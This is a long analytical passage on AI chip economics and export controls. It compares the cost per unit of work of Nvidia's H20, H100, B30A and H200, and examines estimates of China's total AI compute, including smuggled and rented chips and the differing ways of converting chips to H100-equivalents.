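- a four-year life, which Chen and colleagues use for large operators, and 10% interest, for a capital charge of 31.5% a year
- upkeep of 3% of the purchase price a year
- server power of 1.275 kilowatts per H100 and 1.075 per H20, with a PUE of 1.30
- electricity at $0.09 per kilowatt-hour and hosting at $100 per kilowatt per month

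The upkeep, interest, electricity and hosting figures are illustrative.

| Cost per chip-hour | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and upkeep | $1.51 | $0.88 |
| Power and hosting | $0.32 | $0.27 |
| Total | $1.83 | $1.15 |

An H20 costs 63% as much to own as an H100, so it is cheaper per unit of work on any job where it delivers more than 63% of an H100's throughput. When decoding with a dense model, it exceeds 63% up to a batch of about 70 requests, if reading the weights takes most of the H100's time.

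Power and hosting make up 18% of the H100's cost and 24% of the H20's; Chen and colleagues state that the share is typically under 20%. The totals are probably too high for a very large operator. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* uses $1.17 an hour for an H100 owned by such a company, based on SemiAnalysis' July 2026 pricing surveys. The H20 rent of $0.80 in the Step-3 report is also below the $1.15 total here, so large Chinese owners either had lower costs or were renting out their H20s at a loss.

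### A training run

The cost of a training run is:

cost = chip-hours needed × hourly cost ÷ share of hours the cluster is in use

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 2.664 million H800-hours. The same run would cost $5.4 million on H100s. On H20s it would take 17.8 million chip-hours and cost $22.7 million, or 4.2 times as much. These figures assume that H100s would need as many chip-hours as H800s, that an H20 counts as 0.15 H100s, and that the owner keeps either cluster busy 90% of the time.

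If an H20 counts as 0.20 of an H100, which the small-scale tests suggest is possible, the cost falls to $17.0 million. The cost gap between H800s and H20s is smaller at the Step-3 report's cloud rental prices ($5.3 million on H800s and $14.2 million on H20s) because the H20 is relatively cheaper at those prices.

The upfront cost may matter more than the cost of one run. The 2,048 H100s would cost $78 million with their servers and network, while the 13,700 H20s would cost $304 million. A large internet company like Tencent or ByteDance could afford that, so price alone would not stop it from training on H20s.

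### A text-generation service

For inference, the usual measure is the cost of a million tokens. Erdil calculates it by multiplying the chip-seconds each token takes by the price of a chip-second. With an allowance for idle capacity, this becomes:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per chip at full load × utilisation)

Utilisation here means the share of the service's full capacity that customers use, and the examples assume 60%. The DeepSeek-R1 speeds are benchmark results from LMSYS and Ant Group. The Qwen3-235B speeds are theoretical and come from the Step-3 report, for a context of 8,000 tokens. Both sets of speeds cover decode only.

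| Model | H100 tokens per second | H20 tokens per second | H100 cost per million | H20 cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,788 | 713 | $0.30 | $0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3,885 | 2,963 | $0.22 | $0.18 |

Running DeepSeek-R1 costs 2.5 times as much on the H20 as on the H100, but running Qwen3-235B costs 18% less. The difference comes mainly from the models' attention designs. The two rows aren't directly comparable, because real speeds for Qwen3-235B would be lower on both chips.

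Prefill doesn't much change the result for DeepSeek-R1. A request with a 4,096-token prompt and a 1,536-token answer costs $0.66 per million output tokens on H100s and $1.43 on H20s, so the H20 is still 2.2 times as expensive.

*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* makes the same comparison using its own rental prices, assuming perfect hardware use and no idle time. The last column of the next table gives the cost for a service that runs each part of the model on whichever chip is cheaper for that part. Costs are in dollars per million tokens at a context of 8,000 tokens.

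| Model | H800 | H20 | A800 | Cheapest H800 and H20 combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.068 | 0.164 | 0.146 | 0.068 (H800 only) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.143 | 0.075 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Step-3 | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.055 |

The H20's advantage on Qwen3-235B is much larger here, nearly twofold, only because the Step-3 report uses an H800 rental price 2.5 times the H20's, while the ownership costs above differ by a factor of 1.6, so the prices used can affect the comparison as much as the choice of chip.

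Combining chips saves money for two of the three models, but the best chip to pair with an H20 depends on what else is for sale. MegaScale-Infer used H20s for attention and L40S chips for the expert layers. The L40S is a cheaper Nvidia chip that has slow memory but does a lot of arithmetic for its price. On DBRX, a 132-billion-parameter model, this combination had 1.57 times the throughput of H20s alone.

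*AFD-Ledger* (2026) reworked the example for a fixed budget. It estimated 66,100 tokens per second for H20s alone, 96,700 for H20s combined with L40S chips, and 156,300 for L40S chips alone. The test favors the cheaper L40S because the conversations were short (a median of 571 tokens in and 159 out) and users received only about seven tokens per second. The L40S is also well above the 2023 export limit, since its 16-bit speed of 362 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of about 5,800.

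### How much the inputs matter

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the ownership cost. The last two columns are the H20's per-dollar factors.

| Change | H100 per hour | H20 per hour | Arithmetic | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.83 | $1.15 | 0.24 | 1.90 |
| Six-year life | $1.46 | $0.93 | 0.23 | 1.87 |
| 5% interest | $1.68 | $1.06 | 0.24 | 1.89 |
| Power and hosting cost twice as much | $2.15 | $1.42 | 0.23 | 1.81 |
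| Server and network at $5,000 per chip | $1.63 | $0.95 | 0.26 | 2.05 |
| Server and network at $20,000 per chip | $2.22 | $1.54 | 0.22 | 1.72 |
| H20 at $10,000, H100 at $32,000 | $1.98 | $1.06 | 0.28 | 2.23 |
| H20 at $15,000, H100 at $25,000 | $1.70 | $1.26 | 0.20 | 1.62 |

Lifetime, interest and electricity hardly affect the comparison because they change both chips' costs in nearly the same proportion. Only the chip prices and the shared hardware matter much. The H20's arithmetic factor stays between 0.20 and 0.28 and its bandwidth factor between 1.6 and 2.2.

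Utilisation cancels out if both services are equally busy, but otherwise it can outweigh everything in the table. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) kept the model, precision and number of H100s fixed and varied only the request rate. The cost per token changed by a factor of 17.5 to 36.3, depending on the set-up. A company could therefore serve DeepSeek-R1 more cheaply on H20s than a rival could on H100s if it kept its chips more than 2.5 times as busy. For example, H20s in use 90% of the time would be cheaper than H100s in use less than about 36% of the time.

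A cost comparison also has to use the same speed per user for both chips. On InferenceX, an H100 running DeepSeek-R1 costs $0.44 per million tokens at 45 tokens per second per user and $2.11 at 97 tokens per second. An analyst who compares Ant Group's slow, cheap H20 service with the second figure would wrongly conclude that the H20 is the better buy.

### The B30A analysis

The best-known estimate of this kind is IFP's October 2025 analysis of the B30A, a chip that Nvidia was never able to sell. The B30A would reportedly have had one of the B300's two processor dies and four of its eight memory stacks. IFP estimated that a B30A cluster would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster of equal computing power.

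The calculation starts by matching the clusters. A B30A has half the B300's arithmetic speed and half its memory bandwidth, so two B30As match one B300 on both. IFP then compared the costs of twice as many B30As in three categories:

- **Servers.** IFP took reported prices of $53,000 for a B300 and $22,500 for a B30A. An eight-chip H200 server costs about 10 times as much as one H200, and an H20 server about 13 times as much as one H20. Applying those multiples gives $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server, or 55% as much. Twice as many servers then cost 1.1 times as much.
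- **Network.** IFP assumed that the cost rises in proportion to the number of chips, so it doubles.
- **Energy.** IFP assumed that a B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server, the ratio it found between H200 and H20 servers. Two B30A servers then use 0.8 times as much.

The last step weights each category by its share of a typical frontier cluster's cost, again from Epoch AI's data.

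| Category | Share of B300 cluster's cost | B30A cost ÷ B300 cost | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Network | 19% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| Energy | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.24 |

The exact premium is 24%, which IFP rounds to 20% in its summary. It is small because the largest cost barely rises, and nearly all of the increase comes from the network. IFP concluded that Chinese state subsidies could easily cover the extra cost.

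The estimate also assumes that both clusters last equally long and achieve the same utilisation. IFP makes the second assumption because the two chips have the same ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, so developers would divide up a model in similar ways. That seems fair for training, though twice as many chips would mean more failures.

IFP's price for the B30A server is consistent with the chip prices. Eight B300s account for $424,000 of the $530,000 B300 server, which leaves $106,000 for the rest. Adding that to the price of eight B30As gives $286,000, very close to IFP's figure. But the premium depends on the reported price of the B30A, which is 42% of the B300's. If Nvidia had charged exactly half, the premium would have been about 31%.

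The energy assumption is weaker. IFP's figure of 4.2 kilowatts for an H20 server leaves almost no power for the processors, fans and network cards if the chips run at 500 watts each. If a B30A server needs 4.6 kilowatts outside its chips, as a DGX H100 does, and its chips each draw half as much power as a B300, energy use rises by 30% instead of falling, and the total premium is about 29%. None of these changes alters IFP's main point, that two B30As at half the price of a B300 each are nearly as good a buy as one B300.

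### Why the H20 is different

If a chip's performance and price are both halved, its performance per dollar stays about the same, and buyers can make up the lost performance by ordering twice as many. The H20 has 85% less arithmetic throughput than the H100 but more memory bandwidth, so no number of H20s matches an H100 on both measures. It takes 6.7 H20s to match an H100's arithmetic throughput, and together they have eight times its bandwidth. If H20s are instead counted by bandwidth, 0.84 of one equals an H100 but has only an eighth of its arithmetic throughput.

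Applying IFP's method to the H20 requires choosing one measure. The table compares H20 clusters with an H200 cluster, using IFP's cost shares and its server prices of about $150,000 for the H20 and $450,000 for the H200, with power of 8.6 and 10.2 kilowatts per server, respectively.

| | H20s that match one H200 | Servers | Network | Energy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal arithmetic | 6.7 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
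| Equal memory bandwidth | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A Chinese lab would have paid 20–30% more to train on B30As than on B300s, but it pays 240% more to train on H20s than on H200s. Limiting each chip's total performance restricts a buyer much less than raising the cost of each operation.

### Responses and later estimates

The Trump administration decided in November 2025 not to allow exports of the B30A. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a reply to IFP's cost analysis, but it has since argued against comparing chips by arithmetic per dollar in general. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Wants Everyone To Rethink AI TCO* reports that the company thinks customers should look at cost per token instead. By Nvidia's figures, a Blackwell chip costs about twice as much to run as a Hopper chip and has only about twice the arithmetic per dollar, but it can produce tokens for as little as 1/35 of the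 cost.

IFP had already challenged a similar claim in its December 2025 report on the H200. Nvidia had advertised the GB200 as 30 times better at inference. IFP divided this by 2 because developers weren't yet making full use of 4-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 because the test had spread the H200s over a slow network, and by 2.5 because the GB200 costs more. That left the GB200 1.7 times better per dollar. For large mixture-of-experts models at ordinary commercial speeds, experts told IFP to expect an advantage of 2.5 to 5 times.

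SemiAnalysis's later measurements are nearer the top of that range. On DeepSeek-R1, a B300 produces tokens at between a seventh and a quarter of an H100's cost, although the chips' hourly costs and 8-bit speeds imply an advantage of only 1.2 times. The comparison may overstate the B300's advantage, because the H100 has less memory than the H200 that IFP assessed, and InferenceX leaves some chips out of the cost when a system splits prefill from decode. Even so, the measurements support Nvidia's argument that arithmetic per dollar misses a lot. An eight-chip B30A server would have held only half as much of a large model as a B300 server, so its premium for inference could well have exceeded 20%.

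For training, IFP estimated that an H200 cluster costs about 50% more than a B300 cluster. It used cloud rents instead of purchase prices, at $22.58 an hour for an H200 server and $41.24 for a B300 server. It takes 2.25 H200 servers to match the 8-bit speed of one B300 server, and the same weighting gives a premium of 45%.

### Charges on sales to China

US charges can raise the price a Chinese buyer pays without changing the chip. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. To keep the same income per chip, Nvidia would have had to raise the price by 18%. That would lower the H20's per-dollar factors from 0.35 to 0.29 for arithmetic and from 2.8 to 2.3 for bandwidth. If Nvidia absorbed the charge, the factors wouldn't change.

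The deal had little effect on H20 prices because few sales followed. Epoch AI estimates that spending on H20s fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.2 billion in the third.

Nvidia's H200 sales in China, which ended in November 2026, carried a 25% US tariff, according to *Nvidia verkauft keine H200-Chips mehr in China* (Dobler, 2026). A buyer who paid the whole tariff would get 20% less computing power per dollar from an H200 than a buyer elsewhere, which would raise the relative value per dollar of an H20 bought earlier by 25%.

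### Street prices and rents

Shortages can raise prices much more than taxes can. Epoch AI cites H800 street prices of $35,000 to $69,000, though it thinks the top of that range is unrepresentative. At $69,000, an H800 would provide 44% of the H100's arithmetic per dollar.

The Chinese financial site 中财网's *英伟达60万AI芯片积压香港 需求旺盛致价格暴涨* (2026) reports that unofficial mainland quotes for an eight-chip H200 server passed 6 million yuan (over $800,000) in late October 2026, three times the level a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the H200 quote doesn't confirm a sale. It also describes a university tender from the same month that priced two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The server quote works out to 750,000 yuan per chip, which is much higher even after allowing for the rest of the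 server.

There seems to be no reliable 2026 price for the H20. At IFP's 2025 prices for both chips, the H20 provides 0.45 times the H200's arithmetic per dollar. Comparing the H20 server's March 2025 price of 1.1 million yuan with the H200 server's October 2026 price of 6 million yuan gives 0.82, but this figure is higher only because H200 prices rose between the two dates.

华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026), citing the venture capital firm a16z, reports that H200 rents rose 143% and B200 rents 111% between the start of the year and October. If B300 rents rose as fast as B200 rents, repeating IFP's calculation would raise the H200's training premium from 45% to about 59%.

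Contract length matters too. Between May and November, on-demand rents for the B200 rose 28% while two-year contract rents rose 14%, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Long contracts are the better guide to what a chip costs over its life, since on-demand rents reflect that month's demand.

### When money isn't the limit

A price is useful for comparing chips only if buyers can get as many as they want at that price, and in China they mostly can't. In July 2026 the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that H200 exports to China had been minimal (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). James says US licenses allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but EconoTimes reports that the major internet companies each received only around 10,000 on the mainland.

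The tripled server quotes appeared while the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were still waiting for Beijing's approval. The high price is therefore a poor guide to how many H200s exist, and it could fall sharply if Beijing approved the imports. The H20's price, by contrast, didn't reflect how hard the chip was to buy. It was still about $11,000 to $12,000 in 2025, when first Washington and then Beijing stopped most sales.

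Under such limits, a Chinese company with plenty of money should care more about what each available chip can do than about its price. It may sensibly pay three times the usual price for an H200 server, or train on H20s at four times the cost of H100s, if it has no other way to get the computing power.

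## Adding up a fleet: how totals are built and why they disagree

A national total depends on the number of chips as well as the conversion factor. Nvidia doesn't publish how many H20s or H800s it sold, so analysts estimate the number from the company's accounts:

chips sold = revenue from the chip ÷ average price

### From revenue to H20s

Every quarter Nvidia reports its revenue from "compute", which is mostly AI chips and the servers around them. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip types using the company's comments to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price. For the H20, the calculation covers two periods:

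- In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI puts the H20's share at about 13%, or $13.3 billion. At $12,200 per chip, that is 1.09 million H20s.
- In the following quarter, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s. At $11,400 per chip, that is another 400,000.

The total is 1.49 million chips. The revenue figures are more certain than the prices, because Nvidia disclosed the $4.6 billion and the 13% matches China's share of its revenue in 2024. The prices come from press reports, and Epoch AI uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000 per chip for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025. Using the highest price in both years gives a total of 1.24 million chips, and using the lowest gives 1.79 million.

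Both extremes are unlikely, so analysts often sample from the ranges instead. A computer draws a revenue figure and a price at random, divides the revenue by the price, and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts then publish the middle 90% of the results as the range. If the H20's price ranges each cover 90% of the plausible prices and the two years' prices vary independently, sampling the prices alone gives about 1.3 to 1.7 million chips.

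Other reports are consistent with this. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report in which analysts estimated that about 1 million H20s, worth over $12 billion, shipped in 2024. The Institute for Progress wrote in April 2025 that Chinese companies had over 1.3 million H20s on order, worth more than $16 billion, which implies a price of about $12,300 each. Chips on order may not have been delivered, so they don't belong in the count, but the implied price is a useful check.

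Epoch AI also tested its method against Jensen Huang's disclosure that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These errors nearly cancel in the total chip count, but a Blackwell is worth about 2.5 H100s in arithmetic throughput, so the model's total in H100e is about 7% too low. Because the disclosure excluded China, it supports the method but doesn't directly confirm the number of H20s.

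Even a disclosure can be misread. Huang said 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two processor dies in each chip separately, so the number of chips was 3 million. Bookkeeping mistakes can distort totals just as much. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its data on chip owners, which had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. The double counting had added about 1 million H100e to the world total, over four times as much as all of China's H20s contribute.

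### The same chips converted twice

ChinaTalk's counts of 1,495,352 H20s, 116,423 H800s and 121,077 A800s come from Epoch AI's data. The next table shows four ways of converting these chips to H100e, in thousands. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Measure | H20s | H800s | A800s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 224 | 116 | 38 | 378 |
| Serving DeepSeek-R1, with the H20 at 0.3 | 449 | 116 | 38–74 | 603–639 |
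| Mixed inference, with 20% of an H100's time on prefill | 745 | 116 | 62 | 924 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,785 | 116 | 74 | 1,976 |

The same 1.7 million chips therefore equal about 378,000 H100s by peak arithmetic speed and 1.98 million by memory bandwidth, a 5.2-fold difference. The H20 accounts for 98% of the gap and the A800 for the other 2%. The H800 adds nothing to it because it matches the H100 on both measures. Without the H20s, the two totals would be 155,000 and 190,000.

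The bandwidth total is an upper bound because it covers only small-batch decode and assumes other chips do all the prefill. The two middle rows better indicate what the chips could do as a text-generation service. The DeepSeek-R1 row uses benchmark results for the H20, assumes an H800 performs like an H100, and gives only a theoretical range for the A800. The mixed row comes from the roofline model and fits language models with grouped-query attention better than it fits DeepSeek's models.

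The H20 total in H100-equivalents depends far more on the conversion than on the chip count. The price ranges can change the estimated number of H20s by a factor of 1.4, while the choice between converting by arithmetic and by bandwidth changes each chip's H100-equivalent value by a factor of 8.

### ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate

Capped chips are only part of the computing power available to Chinese companies. In 2026 ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimated the total by adding four sources, converting them all to H100-equivalents by peak arithmetic performance.

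| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria has the most confidence in the legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies. The range for these purchases comes mostly from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the controls, so China's share of sales is hard to separate. Nearly all buyers of the later capped chips were Chinese.

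The 90% range for the total is probably too wide. The four low figures add up to 1.75 million and the four high ones to 4.8 million, almost exactly the published ends. All four estimates would have to be badly wrong in the same direction for the total to reach either end. If the errors are independent, the 90% range is closer to 2.2 to 4 million. But the ranges depend on a lot of judgement, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude.

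Converting the H20s by memory bandwidth instead would raise the total from 2.8 million to 4.4 million. That increase of nearly 1.6 million is larger than the width of any of the four sources' ranges. The other chips' totals would change less. Huawei's 910C has a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, according to ChinaTalk, so 650,000 of them would count as 620,000 H100e instead of about 500,000.

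The choice of measure can change which company is China's main supplier. By peak arithmetic, Huawei's chips total about 700,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's figures, compared with 440,000 for Nvidia's legal sales. By memory bandwidth, Nvidia's H20s alone total 1.79 million H100e, while Huawei's chips would total only 1.2 million even if every Ascend 910B counted as a full H100.

### Chips in China and chips that China can use

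Some totals seem to disagree because they measure different things. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e is about 14% of the 20 million that the world's main chip designers had sold, as estimated by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's database of chip imports, which uses customs records and domestic production, gives a lower share. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

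Most of that difference comes from rented chips. A chip in Malaysia that ByteDance rents counts toward Malaysia's total by location, its owner's total by ownership and China's total by access. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world's. The two percentages also cover different periods, so they needn't match exactly.

Estimates of the AI chips physically in China are fairly close. The Chinese government's figure for the end of 2025 converts to 1.6 million H100e, while Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled, imported and domestic chips imply about 1.9 million. ChinaTalk's estimate is 1.8 million, but it relies on Epoch AI's data for both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, so it isn't an independent check on Epoch AI's total. The government collects its own data, but it is unclear whether its figure uses dense speeds and whether companies report their smuggled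 chips.

Counting known data centres gives lower results. The Federal Reserve (2026) did this with Epoch AI's data and warned that its Chinese figures are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

All these totals also go out of date quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100e in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. This one quarter's shipments exceed all the computing power ChinaTalk counted inside China.

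### Smuggled chips

No company reports its revenue from smuggling, so analysts infer the total from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One method starts with the roughly 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing. Two cases account for nearly 90% of this amount. In one, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres appear to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be wrong, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that 25%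 of smuggling is detected, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%, a range that alone can change the estimate eightfold. The method gives about 530,000 H100e.

The other method estimates sales on the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who deal directly with smugglers. This gives about 700,000 H100e. The combined median of 660,000 is closer to this result even though Epoch AI gives the diversion method more weight. This is because both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging random draws from them raises the median.

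Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e, and differences in chip count and conversion contribute about equally to the gap. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 smuggled chips, 23% more than ChinaTalk's 378,000. It also thinks a larger share of them were Blackwells, so its average smuggled chip is worth 1.42 H100e instead of 1.20.

ChinaTalk may also have overvalued the chips smuggled in 2024. It took an estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, and counted each as one H100. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of those chips were A100s, which lowers the year's total to about 103,000 H100e.

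Customs records provide a partial check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. Such gaps can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country, but this one is large and fits other evidence. The research group C4ADS (2026), which used six months of government records to study smuggling routes, says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

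### Rented chips

The largest and least certain component of ChinaTalk's total is the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. To estimate it, Zakaria listed known projects, gave each a range of possible sizes, and applied a multiplier to account for unreported projects. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, has the largest effect on the result.

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated a lower and an upper limit instead. The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from press reports of Chinese companies renting specific amounts. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and subtracted the chips that went to China, to companies that don't offer cloud services, and to leading US AI developers. That left about 9 million that anyone could rent. King thinks the true figure is probably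 near the lower limit, because anything close to 9 million would be far more than journalists have found.

Rented chips tend to be newer than the ones China can buy, so a single contract can add a lot of compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. In peak arithmetic, those chips equal about 34,000 H100e, the same as 228,000 H20s, or 15% of all the H20s China bought.

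Long-distance delays seem unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips abroad for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk says they probably do. The chips that train a model have to exchange data quickly with each other, but they can all be in the same foreign data centre. The engineers in China only need to send instructions and data. A reader commenting on the article made the same point and suggested that Chinese limits on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest models.

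The rented total may soon fall because of the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote access (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers. Its effect will depend on how many licences the bureau grants and how it interprets "significant".

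Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including rented and smuggled chips. It estimates that the American lead in 2027 would double from 6 times to 12 times if the United States strictly enforced its limits on renting and smuggling and also withdrew the H200 licences. If the American total stays the same, that means Chinese companies would lose about half of their computing power. A count that leaves out rented and smuggled chips can't show this effect.

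### The demand-side estimate

The day after its supply-side article, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, that started from the work Chinese AI systems do. ChinaTalk's calculation has four steps:

- Chatbots, business services, recommendation systems, surveillance and other inference need 237,000 H100e running continuously.
- Chips that serve inference are busy 55% of the time, so the work requires 431,000 H100e.
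- Training needs another 128,000 H100e. This comes from 298 million H100e-hours of training a year, on clusters that run for four months at 80% utilisation.
- Only 20% of all the chips China has bought are operating at any given moment, so the total of about 558,000 becomes 2.8 million.

The last step, which multiplies the estimate by five, has the least evidence behind it. ChinaTalk considers 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a total of 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. It says each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100e, but that is an average over the whole range. The change is about 500,000 near 10% and 140,000 near 20%.

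This step also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips that are busy at a given moment, so it should be applied to the computing power in use, which is 237,000 H100e for inference plus an average of 34,000 for training. Dividing that total of 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million. ChinaTalk instead divides the 558,000, which already includes chips that sit idle during quiet periods and in the months between training runs. The higher result is right only if the 20% means the share of chips in service, whether or not they are busy.

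The inputs to the earlier steps are also uncertain. Surveillance, military uses, recommendation systems and other hard-to-observe work make up about a third of the inference total. For business services, ChinaTalk assumes that an H100 processes 222 tokens per second (0.8 million an hour), while DeepSeek reported about 1,850 output tokens per second for each H800 in its decode servers. The real gap is smaller, because DeepSeek also needed chips for prefill and other models may be slower to run, but an efficient service could still need several times fewer chips than ChinaTalk assumes.

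### Whether the two estimates confirm each other

ChinaTalk says the two analysts worked separately and compared results only at the end, and that their near-identical totals suggest they may be on the right track. The agreement is weak evidence, because the demand-side method could have produced almost any total of that general size. The method's answer is within 10% of 2.8 million if utilisation is between about 18% and 22%. Those values cover a fifth of the range ChinaTalk considers plausible, so a utilisation picked at random from that range would give a match this close about one time in five. Correcting the double counting would remove the match.

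The estimates also cover different stocks of chips. The supply-side total includes about 1 million H100e of rented chips, but the demand-side calculation divides by the utilisation of chips that China has purchased. The demand-side estimate is more comparable to the 1.8 million H100e physically in China, and those two figures differ by a million H100e.

The totals also use different units, because an H100e is an amount of peak arithmetic on the supply side but an amount of generated text for much of the demand side. If each H20 delivers 0.3 of an H100's output, serving 237,000 H100e of inference would take 790,000 H20s, which the supply-side method would count as only 118,000 H100e. The more of China's inference runs on H20s, the less the two totals should agree.

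The demand-side estimate is still a useful rough check. It makes a Chinese total of 200,000 or 20 million H100e look unlikely, but it can't help an analyst choose between 1.5 million and 4 million.

### Counting errors and conversion errors

The table separates the main sources of disagreement. The sizes are the differences between the low and high ends of each range.

| Source of disagreement | Difference in H100e | Type of error |
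|---|---|---|
| Price of the H20 | 80,000 | Counting |
| 910C in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic | 240,000 | Conversion |
| Chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1.2 million | Counting |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 1.3 million | Mostly counting |
| H20 by arithmetic or memory bandwidth | 1.6 million | Conversion |
| Share of purchased chips in use (demand side) | 3.7 million | Counting |

Better evidence can reduce counting errors. Court cases may reveal how many chips smugglers moved, and ChinaTalk argues that rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would reveal how much computing power China rents. More evidence about the number of H20s wouldn't settle whether they are worth 224,000 or 1.79 million H100s, because that depends on what the analyst wants to know. Similarly, IFP estimates the American lead in new computing power at 21-fold or 49-fold, depending on how it treats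 4-bit arithmetic.

When comparing countries, a mistake in the price of the H20 affects only China's total. Converting by bandwidth instead of arithmetic changes every country's total, but it helps China most because American companies own few H20s.

### Whether H100-equivalents can be added

Adding H100-equivalents assumes that chips can share work freely and that each one contributes the same amount of compute whatever chips surround it. This is nearly true for inference, where separate servers answer separate requests, but less true for training, because the chips in a single run have to wait for each other.

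Suppose a lab trains a model on 1,000 H800s and 1,000 H20s. Their peak arithmetic adds up to 1,150 H100e. If the software gives every chip the same amount of work, the H800s finish early and wait for the H20s, and the cluster is only as fast as 2,000 H20s, or 300 H100e. To get close to 1,150, the lab would have to give each H800 nearly seven times as much work as each H20.

ChinaTalk's two imaginary countries, each with 2 million H100e, illustrate a broader version of this problem. Nvidiana has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest in a few large data centres and 600,000 H100s and H800s. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million chips: 50,000 of the newest, scattered over several clusters, 450,000 of middling quality, and nearly 6.5 million weak chips such as the H20. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana can train and serve the next generation of leading models.

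The arithmetic in the example doesn't quite work. With the standard factors and Nvidiana's older chips counted as A100s, Nvidiana has about 1.6 million H100e, while Huaweiopolis has between 1.2 and 1.5 million, depending on the factor used for its middling chips. The mismatch may come from the article's B200 figure of about 10 petaflops of dense 8-bit arithmetic, which is roughly twice the chip's real speed.

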